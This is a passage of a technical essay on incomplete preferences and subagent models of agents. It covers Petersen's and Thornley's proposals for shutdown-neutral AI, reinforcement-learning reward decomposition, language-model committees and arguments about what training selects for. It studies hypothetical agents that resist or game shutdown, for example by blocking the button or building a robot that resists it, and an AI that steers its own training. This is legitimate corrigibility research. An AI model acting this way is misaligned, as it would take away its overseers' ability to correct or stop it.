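To illustrate the dispute, suppose an agent prefers a1 to a2 and b1 to b2, but has a preference gap between every a and every b. If it gives up a1 for a later choice between a2 and b2, DSM requires it to pick b2, just as Clara must keep the album.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen and Eric Chen argue that this isn't trammelling. An agent that knows the offers in advance is really choosing between a1 and b2, and it may choose either. They compare it to a hungry and thirsty mule with hay and water each five metres away in different directions. Once the mule sets off, we can predict where it will end up, but only because it has already chosen, and it could have gone the other way. Chance events don't change this if the agent allowed for them, because its plan already covers what to do after each one. Petersen presents this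 as a conceptual argument, not a proof.

### Options the agent had never considered

The argument doesn't cover possibilities that the agent never thought of. Petersen proves some results for these cases, leaving out chance events. If the agent discovers new choices but no new options, no gaps close. For example, an agent that takes b1 over a1 might discover that it can still swap back. Both options are still acceptable, as they were at the start.

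New options can close preference gaps. Suppose the agent chooses b2 over a1, thinking the choice is final, and then learns that it can swap b2 for a2, which it had never considered. Petersen extends DSM so that the agent also refuses anything worse than an option it knowingly passed up. Since a2 is worse than a1, the agent must keep b2, even though it has a preference gap between b2 and a2 and didn't know about a2 when it made its plan.

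Petersen also proves a limit on how many gaps can close this way. Two options are comparable if the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. If comparability is transitive, as preference is, the options fall into separate classes, like the two ladders. The agent can then always choose among the best options from different classes, such as a1 and b1, no matter how many choices it has already made.

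This guarantee is weak. If each ladder had ten options, there would be 100 gaps between an a and a b, and the theorem would apply to only the one between a1 and b1. Petersen accepts that some gaps may close and says the important question is which ones.

The theorem also doesn't apply to many veto committees. David and John disagree about mushroom and anchovy, but both like sausage best. Sausage is therefore comparable with both mushroom and anchovy, but those two aren't comparable with each other, so the pizzas don't divide into classes.

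### Whether the agent picks a ranking at the start

Wentworth objected that DSM just moves all the trammelling to the beginning. The agent picks one of the permitted plans and from then on acts as if it had a complete ranking that favours that plan. We may not know in advance which ranking, but he doesn't think that makes the agent's preferences incomplete in any useful sense. An agent meant to accept shutdown might pick a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, and then stop its operators from pressing it.

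Petersen replied that what an agent happens to choose once doesn't show what it would choose next time. In one of his examples, the agent first takes either a2 or b1, then takes either a1 or b2, and keeps both. There are four possible results:

| What the agent takes | Does DSM permit it? | A complete ranking that leads to it, best first |
|---|---|---|
| a2, then a1 | Yes | a1, a2, b1, b2 |
| b1, then a1 | Yes | a1, b1, a2, b2 |
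| b1, then b2 | Yes | b1, b2, a1, a2 |
| a2, then b2 | No, because b1 and a1 together are better | None |

No complete ranking permits all three of the results that DSM permits. Such a ranking would have to tie a2 with b1 to permit either option at the first choice. But a1 would then rank above b2, so the agent could never end up with b1 and b2. Petersen is therefore right that a complete ranking would give false predictions about what the agent might do.

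But each result that DSM permits fits some complete ranking, and DSM forbids the only result that fits none. In this example, an observer who watches the agent once can't distinguish it from an agent that picked a completion at random and followed it. So Wentworth's description also holds, and it is more relevant if the agent will make its plan only once.

DSM also doesn't prevent the behaviour he fears. Suppose the agent has b1 and an operator is about to replace b1 with a1. The agent can stop the operator, but the effort would leave it with b2. The agent has a preference gap between a1 and b2, so DSM lets it resist. Petersen agrees that DSM alone doesn't make an agent safe to shut down, and relies on other parts of Thornley's proposal for that.

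Wentworth then proposed a test based on revealed preferences, the preferences an observer would infer from the agent's behaviour. A useful agent that leaves its shutdown button alone should spend no resources on getting the button pressed or keeping it unpressed. It should still spend resources on getting better results, whether or not the button is pressed.

Such behaviour can reveal a gap. Let the a's be outcomes where nobody presses the button and the b's be outcomes where someone does. Suppose the agent would pay $3 to move from a2 to a1, but wouldn't pay $1 to move from a2 to b1, or from b1 to a1. If one utility function measured everything in dollars, b1 would be worth at most $1 more than a2, and a1 at most $1 more than b1. So a1 would be worth at most $2 more than a2, and the agent wouldn't pay $3 to move between them.

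Petersen broadly accepted this reasoning, but had not yet worked out how an agent following DSM and Thornley's other conditions would behave. His results made him optimistic because the gap between the best options of different classes remains. It remained unsettled whether a capable agent of this kind would keep turning down both $1 offers.

### Trading one completion against another

Another commenter argued that an agent doesn't need real subagents to behave like a group that has agreed to trade. Suppose the agent starts with a2 and can swap it for b1, then swap b1 for a1. It misses a guaranteed gain if it refuses the first swap because it has no preference between a2 and b1. If it accepts both swaps, it does what two cooperating subagents would do. An agent with a shutdown button might similarly arrange to start up again in better circumstances, then let someone press the button to avoid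 detection.

Petersen answered that DSM permits the agent to end with either a1 or b1, so the agent has no reason to push towards either. The commenter pointed out that the first swap is still compulsory. DSM rules out keeping a2 because a1 is available later, and the only way to a1 is through b1. In the same way, DSM requires David and John to give up mushroom for anchovy.

The commenter is right, and Petersen did not answer the point in the thread. His theorem covers the choice between a1 and b1, but not the one between a2 and b1. If the b's are outcomes where someone has pressed the button, the agent now has a reason to get it pressed.

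The commenter also considered an agent that breaks ties in favour of the kind of outcome it already has. It would start with a2, pass through b1, and finish with a1. But if it started with the button unpressed, it would steer towards the best unpressed outcome it could foresee, and might block the button to reach it. Nobody answered this objection either.

### Preferences only between lives of equal length

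DSM leaves these problems to the rest of Thornley's proposal, and the current version of that proposal is in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025). POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". A trajectory is roughly one possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of time steps before shutdown. The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley counts an agent as preferring one option to another if it would always choose the first, and as lacking a preference if it would choose between them at random.

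Each length is therefore like one of the ladders, and no improvement to a short life, however large, makes the agent prefer it to a long one. Thornley argues that this doesn't mean the agent would decide at random whether to resist shutdown, because a competent agent never chooses between definite lengths. If it gave some length a probability of zero and updated by Bayes' rule, no evidence could raise that probability. So it should give every possible length some probability whatever it does, and resisting shutdown only changes those probabilities.

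Thornley then assumes that an agent won't give anything up to change the chances of outcomes it has no preference between. If you have no preference among the flavours on an ice-cream shop's prize wheel, you won't give the seller a dollar to bias the spin. It follows that the agent never gives anything up to make one length more likely than another, a property he calls Neutrality.

In his main example, training has gone wrong and the agent cares only about making paperclips. The agent can allow shutdown or spend a paperclip's worth of resources resisting it.

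| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a short life | 90% | 10% |
| Paperclips in a short life | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips in a long life | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist. A neutral agent allows shutdown, because resisting leaves it with one paperclip fewer at either length.

The argument fails without the gaps between lengths. If the agent preferred a long life with two paperclips to a short life with one, it would have a reason to give something up for a better chance of the long life. Indifference wouldn't help much. An agent indifferent between those two lives would prefer a long life with three paperclips to the short one, so one extra paperclip could give it a reason to resist shutdown. Thornley cites two theorems, one by Soares and colleagues and one of his own, which show that agents with complete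 preferences will rarely lack a preference about when they shut down.

Even with the gaps in place, Neutrality prevents resistance only if some way of allowing shutdown is at least as good as resisting for every length of life and better for at least one. An agent could build its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because the site was the most convenient. Or it might reason that if it resisted and survived, it must be powerful enough to make ten more paperclips. Resisting would then be better in a long life and worse in a short one, so Neutrality wouldn't determine which option the agent chose. Thornley expects such cases to be rare, and expects any deliberate resistance to use few resources and be easy to notice.

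### Complete preferences in use

Neutrality also doesn't determine whether an agent should invest. Suppose it can either earn its user $1 immediately or invest, which earns nothing immediately and $3 later if it is still running. Earning $1 is better if the agent shuts down early, and investing is better if it keeps running. Thornley therefore adds further conditions, from which he derives a rule called Neutrality+. The agent works out its expected utility for each length of time it might run, then adds up the results without weighting them by how likely each length is. The immediate dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the investment scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

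This rule ranks any two options that give some chance to the same finite set of lengths. As Thornley points out, if a competent agent only ever chooses between such options, its preferences are complete in every choice it faces once in use. The gaps in its preferences are between options it meets only in training, where it learns from them to ignore the chances of different lengths. Later choices therefore have no gaps to close, but only because the agent already ranks everything it can choose.

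The agent still isn't an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, because it disregards how its actions affect the chance of shutdown. It would steal $2 for its user instead of earning $1 legally, even if the theft made early shutdown 99 per cent likely and would probably cost the user $100 later. Thornley replies that people could shut the agent down and retrain it not to steal.

Its preferences also violate independence, which can give it a reason to resist shutdown after all. In another of his examples, a coin lands at the first time step, and the agent earns $2 over the first two steps either way. After heads, it has a long life but earns nothing more. After tails, its operators will probably shut it down early, but it earns another $3 if they don't. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown if the coin lands tails. (Thornley's text says heads, but his probabilities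 fit only tails.)

| | No robot | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Long life after heads, earning $2 | 50% | 50% |
| Short life after tails, earning $2 | 40% | 10% |
| Long life after tails, earning $5 | 10% | 40% |
| Average earnings in a short life | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Average earnings in a long life | $2.50 | $3.33 |

The robot makes a larger share of the long lives profitable, so the agent builds it if doing so costs nothing. If a dollar counts equally at both lengths, an agent following Neutrality+ would pay up to about 42 cents to build it. But once the coin has landed tails, the agent wouldn't pay anything to resist.

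This resembles a trade that worried Wentworth, in which one subagent cares about outcomes where the button is pressed and the other about outcomes where it is unpressed. Both can gain if the agent gets the button pressed when pressing it is especially valuable and keeps it unpressed when leaving it unpressed is especially valuable. The trade doesn't require a preference between pressed and unpressed outcomes, so preserving the gaps doesn't prevent it.

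Thornley thinks that building such a robot will usually take too many resources to be worthwhile, and that an agent that does build one will use the method that takes the fewest, which its operators are likely to notice. He also admits that money pumps for independence might lead agents to change their own preferences, and gives a similar reply. Both replies are predictions about the resources that resistance will require, and they don't follow from the theorems.

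### Gaps in the human's preferences

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) also connect preference gaps with shutdown, but the gaps are in the preferences of the person the machine serves. They study a game in which a robot learns what a human wants from the human's choices, and can then act, do nothing, or let the human decide whether to switch it off. The robot always defers to a fully rational human, but it defers to a human who makes mistakes only if it accounts for its uncertainty about what the human wants.

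People who train language models often ask someone to pick the better of two answers without letting them say that the two can't be compared. Someone with a preference gap may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that this makes the person look irrational to a robot, which can weaken the robot's reason to defer to them. They conclude that the robot's model of human preferences must allow for gaps.

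They give up continuity for the shutdown problem. Their robot has lexicographic preferences, in which obeying a shutdown instruction comes before any task, however valuable. If the human tells the robot to keep running, it should do so, and it therefore has no standing preference for being on or off.

A lexicographic ranking can be complete, so this approach doesn't require incomplete preferences. But when the robot is uncertain, even a slight difference in the chance that it will obey a later instruction outweighs the whole task.

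## Agents built from sub-policies in reinforcement learning

The representation theorems describe an agent as a committee even if it has no parts. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, engineers have built agents with separate parts. The designer divides the reward among several sub-policies, each of which scores actions for one goal, and an arbitrator combines the scores to choose an action. Because the designer specified each sub-policy's reward, anyone can check whether the whole agent wastes any of that reward.

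### Adding up action values

An action value is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes a particular action now and follows some policy from then on. Later rewards count for less: the agent multiplies a reward that arrives t steps later by γ^t, where γ is its discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The value of action a in situation x under policy π is therefore

Q_π(x, a) = E[r_0 + γ·r_1 + γ²·r_2 + …],

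where r_t is the reward t steps later. This depends on the later policy as well as on the action. Sacrificing a queen may be a fine move for a grandmaster and a blunder for a beginner who won't find the follow-up.

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed an agent in which each subagent learns action values for its own reward and sends them to an arbitrator, which takes the action with the highest sum. They thought this better than having subagents only recommend actions. Suppose a delivery robot has one subagent for speed and another for keeping away from people. The first gives 10 to turning left, 9 to going straight on and 0 to turning right, and the second gives 0, 9 and 10. If each recommended only its highest-valued action, neither would recommend going straight on, although it has the highest total, 18.

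Whether the sum is right depends on which later policy the parts use in their calculations. If they all use the policy that the whole agent will follow, their values add up to the whole agent's value for the total reward, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Sarsa, a standard learning method, works this way. After each step, part j moves its estimate towards

r_j + γ·Q_j(x', a'),

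where r_j is the reward it just received, x' is the new situation and a' is the action that the arbitrator takes there. Adding this up over all the parts gives the total reward plus γ times the summed value of a'. The arbitrator always picks the a' with the highest sum, at least once it has stopped experimenting. So the sums satisfy the same equation as the action values of a single agent that maximises total reward, and that equation has only one solution. Russell and Zimdars conclude that the parts together arrive at the best policy for the total reward.

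This committee is coherent, because it maximises Harsanyi's weighted sum, with each member's discounted reward as that member's utility. But the members must share a discount factor for their rewards to add up over time, as Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues point out in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (2017). If one member were more patient than another, the agent might reverse its plans as Ruth and Leo did.

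### Three goals and an agent that never moves

Q-learning, another standard method, replaces Q_j(x', a') with the highest value that part j gives to any action in the new situation. Each part then calculates as if it would choose every later action itself. This is correct for an agent on its own, but Russell and Zimdars found that it can lead to a worse policy for a committee. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that they showed this by counterexample.

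An example from Laroche and colleagues shows how much worse. An agent stands in a maze with a wall to the south. There is a fruit two steps to the north, another to the east and a third to the west, each worth 1. The agent can't move diagonally, and if it walks into the wall, it stays where it is. The discount factor is 0.9, and each fruit has its own sub-policy.

| Sub-policy | Value of staying | Value of a step north |
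|---|---|---|
| North fruit | 0.9² = 0.81 | 0.9 |
| East fruit | 0.9² = 0.81 | 0.9³ = 0.729 |
| West fruit | 0.9² = 0.81 | 0.9³ = 0.729 |
| Sum | 2.43 | 2.358 |

Staying delays every fruit by one step. A step north brings one fruit closer but takes the agent a step away from the other two, and it would have to retrace that step to reach them. A step east or west has the same total as a step north, so the agent stays. Its situation is then unchanged, so it keeps staying forever.

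No policy could earn 2.43. That is the value of collecting all three fruits on the third step, which is impossible because they are in different places. The best route reaches one fruit on the second step, another on the sixth and the last on the tenth, which is worth 0.9 + 0.9⁵ + 0.9⁹ ≈ 1.88. Going to one fruit and then stopping would earn 0.9, and standing still would earn nothing.

So the agent follows a dominated strategy by every sub-policy's standard, because each would get its fruit on the tour and none gets anything from standing still. When a veto committee refuses a swap, by contrast, the refusal protects at least one member from a loss.

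The agent gets stuck like Petersen and Chen's mule, but because staying has a strictly higher sum, not because its options are equally good. Tossing a coin to break ties therefore wouldn't help. Laroche and colleagues note that the agent can also get stuck while moving, wandering around a group of similar places without ever finishing a goal.

More goals make the problem worse. Suppose there are n goals, each two steps away along a different path. Staying beats moving when

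n·γ² > γ + (n − 1)·γ³,

which holds exactly when γ is between 1/(n − 1) and 1. With two goals this never happens, with three it happens above 0.5, and with eleven it happens above 0.1. Two goals can still cause a standstill if reaching one rules out the other. In a simpler example from Laroche and colleagues, the agent can reach either of two goals immediately, and doing so ends the episode. If each goal is worth 1, a discount factor of 0.9 gives staying a value of 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, so the agent never takes either.

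Someone who doesn't know the sub-policies' rewards can't tell from the motionless agent's behaviour that anything is being wasted. The behaviour fits a utility function that ranks standing still above everything else, and one could also describe the agent as indifferent between all options, like the rock in Thornley's exchange with Yudkowsky. The coherent committee and the motionless one can have the same members, rewards and arbitrator. They differ only in what the members' calculations assume about who will choose the later actions.

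### What it costs to avoid a standstill

The most direct remedy is to have each sub-policy learn its values under the joint policy, as Russell and Zimdars recommend. Laroche and colleagues prove that this leads to the best policy if every sub-policy sees the whole situation. But designers often split an agent up so that each part can ignore most of the situation.

Their test game, Pac-Boy, has two randomly moving ghosts and 75 places where a fruit might be, which makes about 10²⁸ possible situations. A sub-policy responsible for one fruit has to track only Pac-Boy's position and whether that fruit is still there, which makes 152 situations. But it then can't predict where the arbitrator will go next, because that depends on the ghosts and the other fruits. It has to use an estimate, so the proof no longer guarantees that learning will converge. In their experiments it always did, and the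 agent played nearly as well as possible, though it had some trouble with the last few fruits.

Another remedy is to lower the discount factor. With Q-learning and a factor of 0.9, Pac-Boy went straight to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With a factor of 0.4, he played almost perfectly and tended to finish about 20 turns sooner than under the joint-policy method. A theorem rules out standstills if the agent can undo every move, no reward is negative, and the discount factor is at most 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of actions. The theorem doesn't cover Pac-Boy at 0.4, because the limit for his four actions is one-third and the reward for touching a ghost is −10.

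A sub-policy with a low discount factor gives little weight to distant rewards. With a factor of 0.4, a fruit six steps away is worth about 0.01, compared with 0.59 with a factor of 0.9. When Laroche and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, the sub-policies with the lower factor could reliably detect only nearby fruits. They did worse than sub-policies that planned under the joint policy, even when the latter faced noise with a hundred times the variance.

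Every sub-policy can also calculate as if all later actions were random. The sub-policies then share the same assumption about the future, so their sum is consistent and no standstill occurs. But the assumption is false. The resulting policy beats acting at random but may do little better, and it is too cautious near danger. For example, it would avoid a bridge because someone walking at random would probably fall off. Pac-Boy seldom collected all the fruit this way. Still, in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) used a method of this kind to reach above-human scores on the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man.

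Some tasks need no fix, because a standstill can't occur if no action is worse for any goal than wasting a turn. Laroche and colleagues give the example of scheduling, where working on one task doesn't undo progress on the others. Navigating a maze doesn't qualify, because a step towards one goal is often a step away from another. Even where standstills can't occur, the agent may take a roundabout route to its goals.

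Designers may accept some waste because the wasteful values are easier to learn. In another experiment, Laroche and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 positions from a small grid with five fruits. If the network had learned perfectly, it would have played better using the true values of the best tour than using the selfish sub-policies' values. With only 1,000 examples, it played better using the selfish values, except that performance fell sharply as the discount factor approached 1. An agent with limited training can therefore collect more reward as a slightly incoherent committee than as a poorly trained single agent.

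### Parts that only divide the work

Many agents have parts that do not need to resolve disagreements. An option is a sub-policy with rules for when it can start and when it stops, such as one that walks to a door. In a mixture of experts, one part of a neural network sends each input to a few specialised parts. If the designer trains all of these parts for the same overall reward, they have different jobs but no conflicting preferences for an arbitrator to settle. Parts also often take turns controlling the agent. *Improving Scalability of Reinforcement Learning by Separation of Concerns*, by van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, describes the traditional hierarchy as one in which an agent has control until it has solved its part of the task.

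Designers may even divide up the reward without creating separate goals. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that learns the values of positive and negative rewards separately. The two parts resemble subagents, one for gains and the other for losses, but the method separates them because it takes logarithms, which are undefined for negative numbers.

A sub-policy can develop its own goal if the designer rewards it for finishing its job quickly. Suppose a robot has to leave a room and reach a charger. One door is 2 steps from the robot and 12 steps from the charger, and the other is 5 steps from the robot and 3 steps from the charger. A sub-policy rewarded only for leaving the room quickly takes the nearer door, so the trip takes 14 steps instead of 8. By the definition used for committees, this sub-policy is a subagent, even though the designer thought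 of it as a tool.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* accepts this kind of loss. Its method finds a recursively optimal policy, in which each sub-policy does its own job as well as possible given the sub-policies below it, regardless of what happens after it finishes. In the paper's experiments, this policy was much faster to learn than one without a hierarchy, and one can then use the learned values to compute a better policy that ignores the hierarchy. The alternative is to give each sub-policy the value of every possible finishing point for the rest of the task. Storing these values can take a lot of memory because they depend on everything that comes later, but Marthi, Russell and Andre (2006), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, found a way to break them into smaller pieces in many cases.

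### Committees of language models

Engineers also combine whole language models into committees that exchange arguments and then vote or agree on a recommendation. Designers usually don't specify a reward for each model, so researchers have to look for inconsistency in the group's choices.

Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, tested whether a committee's choices depend on how a question is worded. For 20 rounds, five agents discussed a policy question with three options. The researchers removed all randomness, so that an exact repeat always gave the same result, then rephrased or reformatted the question without changing its facts or options. Across 12 questions, these changes often altered the committee's recommendation. The recommendations often varied less when the members judged independently and only once,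 so discussion seems to magnify small differences in their first responses.

In a second test, Shimao and colleagues kept the wording fixed and ran commercial models at a setting that many users expect to remove nearly all randomness. Judging by the fitted rate, on one health question the gap between repeated runs of a committee of identical agents grew by a factor of about 1.5 between the third round and the last. The factor was about 2.5 when the agents had different roles, about 5 when they were different models without roles, and about 2.4 when they were different models with roles. Showing the agents fewer of the earlier arguments reduced the growth on all four questions where the researchers tried it. The first test used a small open model and the second mostly used GPT-4.1-mini, so stronger models may behave differently.

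Wording shouldn't decide between two options if the group ranks one above the other. But these results don't show that the committees' preferences contain cycles, or that anyone could exploit the committees. A veto committee's choice between pepperoni and mushroom can also depend on how the waiter reads the menu, because its preferences leave the choice open. Telling these cases apart would require improving one option slightly to see whether the wording still mattered, or offering the committee a series of swaps. Shimao and colleagues did neither. Variation between runs is similarly ambiguous. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that a chooser can answer the same question differently on different occasions without being irrational, so one first needs a standard for how often it must pick an option before that counts as a preference.

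If a group ranks options by their average score, the ranking can't contain a cycle. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) makes this point about repeated judgments by one model, and reports more intransitivity when the model compared answers in pairs. Majority votes on pairs can produce cycles. According to *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), this happens for about 6 per cent of the ways to divide voters among the six possible rankings of three answers. A reward model, which gives each answer one score, can't reproduce a cyclic preference.

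*Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures of performance, such as accuracy and running time, as voters choosing between language models, and found at least one voting cycle in 51 of 57 exam subjects. But it tried many sets of three measures and counted a subject if any set produced a cycle, so the result doesn't show how often a particular set would. In *LLM Economist* (2025), 100 simulated agents elected someone to set taxes each year, and the winner changed almost every year. This could be a sign of a voting cycle, but it is weak evidence because each winner's taxes also changed the circumstances in which the agents next voted.

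Averaging is safe for ranking options by a single score, but not for answering several connected questions. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) shows that a group can contradict itself if it averages its members' answers to each question separately. Suppose one adviser expects a shop to sell 10 items at $2 each and another expects 2 items at $10 each. Both predict revenue of $20. The averages are 6 items, $6 each and $20 in revenue, but 6 items at $6 each would bring in $36.

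A committee may also be inconsistent because its members are. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reports that single language models, especially weaker ones, often have intransitive preferences. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families judge pairs of answers, and the verdict reversed in 55.4 per cent of pairs when they swapped the order of the answers. The choice of judges mattered less, changing 18.5 per cent of outcomes compared with a balanced panel. Designers often assign roles to make members disagree, but this may make each member less consistent. *Revealed Rationality* cites a 2025 finding by Wen that telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert makes its choices considerably less consistent with maximising any one utility function.

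When such a group does agree, the agreement may not come from its procedure. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) gave groups of agents the starting answers of real people who had discussed a logic puzzle. The agents reached full consensus more often than the people had, by 34 to 44 percentage points in the two fairest comparisons, but groups that agreed were no more reliably right. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) used an index of whether people who agree about the reasons also agree about what to do. This bears on Mongin's worry about spurious unanimity. In 1,980 discussions among five agents, the index rose only slightly, and mostly on practical questions rather than ethically contested ones.

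*The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) suggests one explanation. Its groups mostly ended up with the answer the underlying model gave when asked directly, even if the agents had started with different evidence and opinions. Using different models may not be enough to avoid this overlap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a majority of nine judges was right 72 per cent of the time, while nine judges with independent errors would have been right about 94 per cent. Such a group can choose consistently without reconciling different preferences, because its members had much the same preferences to begin with.

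## Arguments about what training selects for

People assemble committees of language models, but if a single trained network contains subagents, its training must have produced them. Writers on AI disagree about whether training tends to leave a network with several competing goals or to merge them into one.

### What competition removes

Wentworth's case for agents with several goals depends on what selection acts against. In *Why Subagents?* he notes that people usually expect efficiency because of selection pressure, such as evolution or market competition, and that this pressure seldom acts against path-dependence in itself. For example, an animal that burned energy walking in circles would starve, but one that stayed at whichever of two equally good feeding grounds it found first would do fine.

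Soares objects in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* that path-dependent systems pass up certain gains. This objection is stronger for machines that learn from reward than for markets. Missing a gain of $10 lowers an agent's total by as much as losing $10 to a dealer, so a training method that responds only to the total treats them the same. Wentworth's distinction then protects only path-dependence that doesn't lower the total, like the animal's loyalty to one feeding ground.

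### Values tied to contexts

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), summarises a theory by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who was then a CHAI researcher. They think human values are "shards", influences on a person's decisions that become active in particular contexts. Suppose someone tells a joke and a friend smiles. The smile triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it. Those thoughts then occur more easily in similar company, and over time the person comes to value friendship.

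A shard can become more sophisticated. *Shard Theory*, an assessment from 2024, retells Pope and Turner's example of a baby who likes juice. The baby learns to grab the pouch, then to move around looking for it, and then to work out where it might be. AI developers also often use reinforcement learning, so the same might happen in machines.

An agent like this can rank two options one way in one context and the other way in another, as Wentworth's traveller does with New York and Boston. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* explains why reward needn't prevent this. Turner thinks rewarding a robot for picking up trash is usually more accurately described as strengthening whatever computations made it recognise the trash, go to it and put it away. Many practitioners instead treat a reward as a statement of how good an outcome is. Strengthening those computations doesn't require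 the robot to weigh trash against everything else it might encounter.

One critic complained that shard theory only restates the common view that neural networks are collections of heuristics. He wanted a theory of how heuristics combine into subagents that become more goal-directed at higher levels. The complaint is fair, because a reflex to grab any visible juice pouch has no preferences and so isn't a subagent. A shard is a subagent only once it supports many ways of getting juice and favours whichever works best.

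### How separate goals could arise and last

In *Selection processes for subagents*, Ryan Kidd (2022) suggests several ways that selection could favour separate goal-directed parts. One is a need for speed. An animal that meets a predator may have to fight if the predator is weak and flee if it is slow. Planning both responses at once saves time if the animal can't yet tell which one it will need. Another is a need to predict other people. A brain that does this by simulating their goals might start using the simulations to make its own decisions.

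Kidd also argues that training may find several small circuits more easily than one large circuit. A small circuit fixes fewer of a network's parameters, so more of the possible networks contain it. For example, suppose each parameter has two settings, four separate goals need 10 parameters each, and a unified goal needs 60. The four goals fix 40 parameters in total, so about a million times as many networks contain them as contain the unified goal. But if the unified goal needs only 30 parameters, about a thousand times as many networks contain it as contain the four goals. The argument therefore depends on which arrangement needs fewer parameters for a given task.

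Most of Kidd's mechanisms explain why a network would have separate parts, not why those parts would want different things. For example, the planners for fighting and fleeing both serve the animal's survival. A commenter offered a more direct source of conflict. People can't hold an entire future in mind, so they think about one aspect at a time, and the same future can be attractive or unattractive depending on which aspect they consider.

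Ngo describes two opposing pressures in *Coalitional agency*. As agents become more intelligent, they tend to organise their goals into a simpler system. But an agent also has a reason to preserve the goals it already has. Preserving them completely would be awkward, because a medieval believer who stopped believing in souls would have to keep acting on what would be true if souls existed. Ngo therefore expects a bargain in which goals that gained influence early keep some of it, even after other goals have become much more sophisticated.

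This assumes that goals can affect how training changes them. Ngo raises the objection that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a neural network's parameters, works without the network's consent. He replies that an AI might eventually choose some of its own training data, persuade people to change the training, or control which actions it tries and so which ones get reinforced. Each of these requires a goal-directed part that understands its situation. Ngo admits that this is speculative, and less plausible for simpler parts.

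### The case for one goal

Wentworth and Lorell's contract requires foresight, and *Why Not Subagents?* allows that this could come from training instead of the subagents. The parts of a network can then be short-sighted, because training adjusts them according to how well the whole network performed.

Training also discourages preference gaps because reward is a single number. Suppose an agent keeps whichever it has of the egg and the album, even if someone offers to add a dollar to the other. If a trainer gives 5 points for ending up with either, the agent loses nothing by keeping what it has. But if the egg with a dollar earns 5.1, an agent that refuses to trade the album for it loses 0.1. Changing the album's score doesn't solve the problem, because the score can't equal both 5 and 5.1. An agent can therefore treat two options as tied without losing reward, but if it still has no preference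 after one option improves slightly, it will lose reward in at least one possible swap.

Another commenter argued from simplicity, claiming that for any capable agent with preference gaps, one can usually construct an equally capable agent with complete preferences, which will often be simpler and more natural. Someone cited Petersen's DSM as a counterexample. The commenter replied that an agent with complete preferences wouldn't need a rule like DSM, though he thought DSM was promising for designers who want unusual preferences, such as indifference to shutdown.

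He is right that DSM adds something for the agent to keep track of, but completing preferences can also add information. If an agent has two separate rankings of ten options each, there are 184,756 ways to merge them into one ranking without ties. Identifying one of these takes 17 or 18 yes-or-no answers. Some merged rankings have short descriptions, such as "everything in the first list beats everything in the second", but the one that earns the most reward may not be among them. A short description also doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will reach that ranking from the network's starting point.

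A sufficiently knowledgeable network might also adopt reward itself as its single goal. One of Turner's critics argued that if a network understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour it over time. Turner's view is that training can strengthen only computations that occur, so it cannot strengthen reasoning about reward in a network that never uses such reasoning when choosing. Another commenter pointed out that Turner's argument concerns methods that adjust a policy directly, whereas an agent that predicts the rewards of different plans and chooses the plan with the highest is already aiming at reward.

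Researchers also select among training methods and keep those that earn more reward. *Reward is the optimization target* raises the possibility that this selection produces policies that care about reward. One reply granted that the designers of the AI system Dreamer had worked hard to find an effective method, but judged that this selection was probably too weak to have that effect.

### One gap, inside training and outside it

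A small example shows what these arguments can and can't establish. Suppose a program trades pizzas for David and John, and its trainer rewards it with the sum of their utilities. Mushroom gives David 1 and John 2, for a reward of 3, while anchovy gives David 3 and John 1, for a reward of 4. The program starts with something close to John's veto. When it has mushroom and someone offers anchovy, it accepts only 10 per cent of the time. It behaves this way at home and in restaurants, but it is trained only at home.

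Let the chance of accepting be p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is a number that training can adjust. If the offer comes up in a fraction f of training episodes and accepting it raises the reward by d, the expected reward increases with θ at a rate of

f·p·(1 − p)·d.

This is a simple case of the policy gradient, which many reinforcement learning methods use. Training raises θ in proportion to this rate. At home, where f and d are both 1, the rate starts at 0.09 and the program gradually learns to accept. In restaurants, f is 0, so a separate θ for restaurants would never change.

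Real networks use many of the same parameters in different situations. Suppose θ is the sum of two numbers, one shared by all places and one specific to each place. Training at home changes the shared number and the home number equally.

| | At home | In restaurants |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of accepting before training | 10% | 10% |
| After training, with nothing shared | 90% | 10% |
| After training, with a shared number | 90% | 50% |

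If nothing is shared between home and restaurants, training at home removes the gap only at home, where it reduced reward, even though the gap does just as much harm in restaurants. If the two settings share a number, training at home also removes part of the restaurant gap. A program that had learned to predict the pair's total utility and plan for it might accept in restaurants from the first evening.

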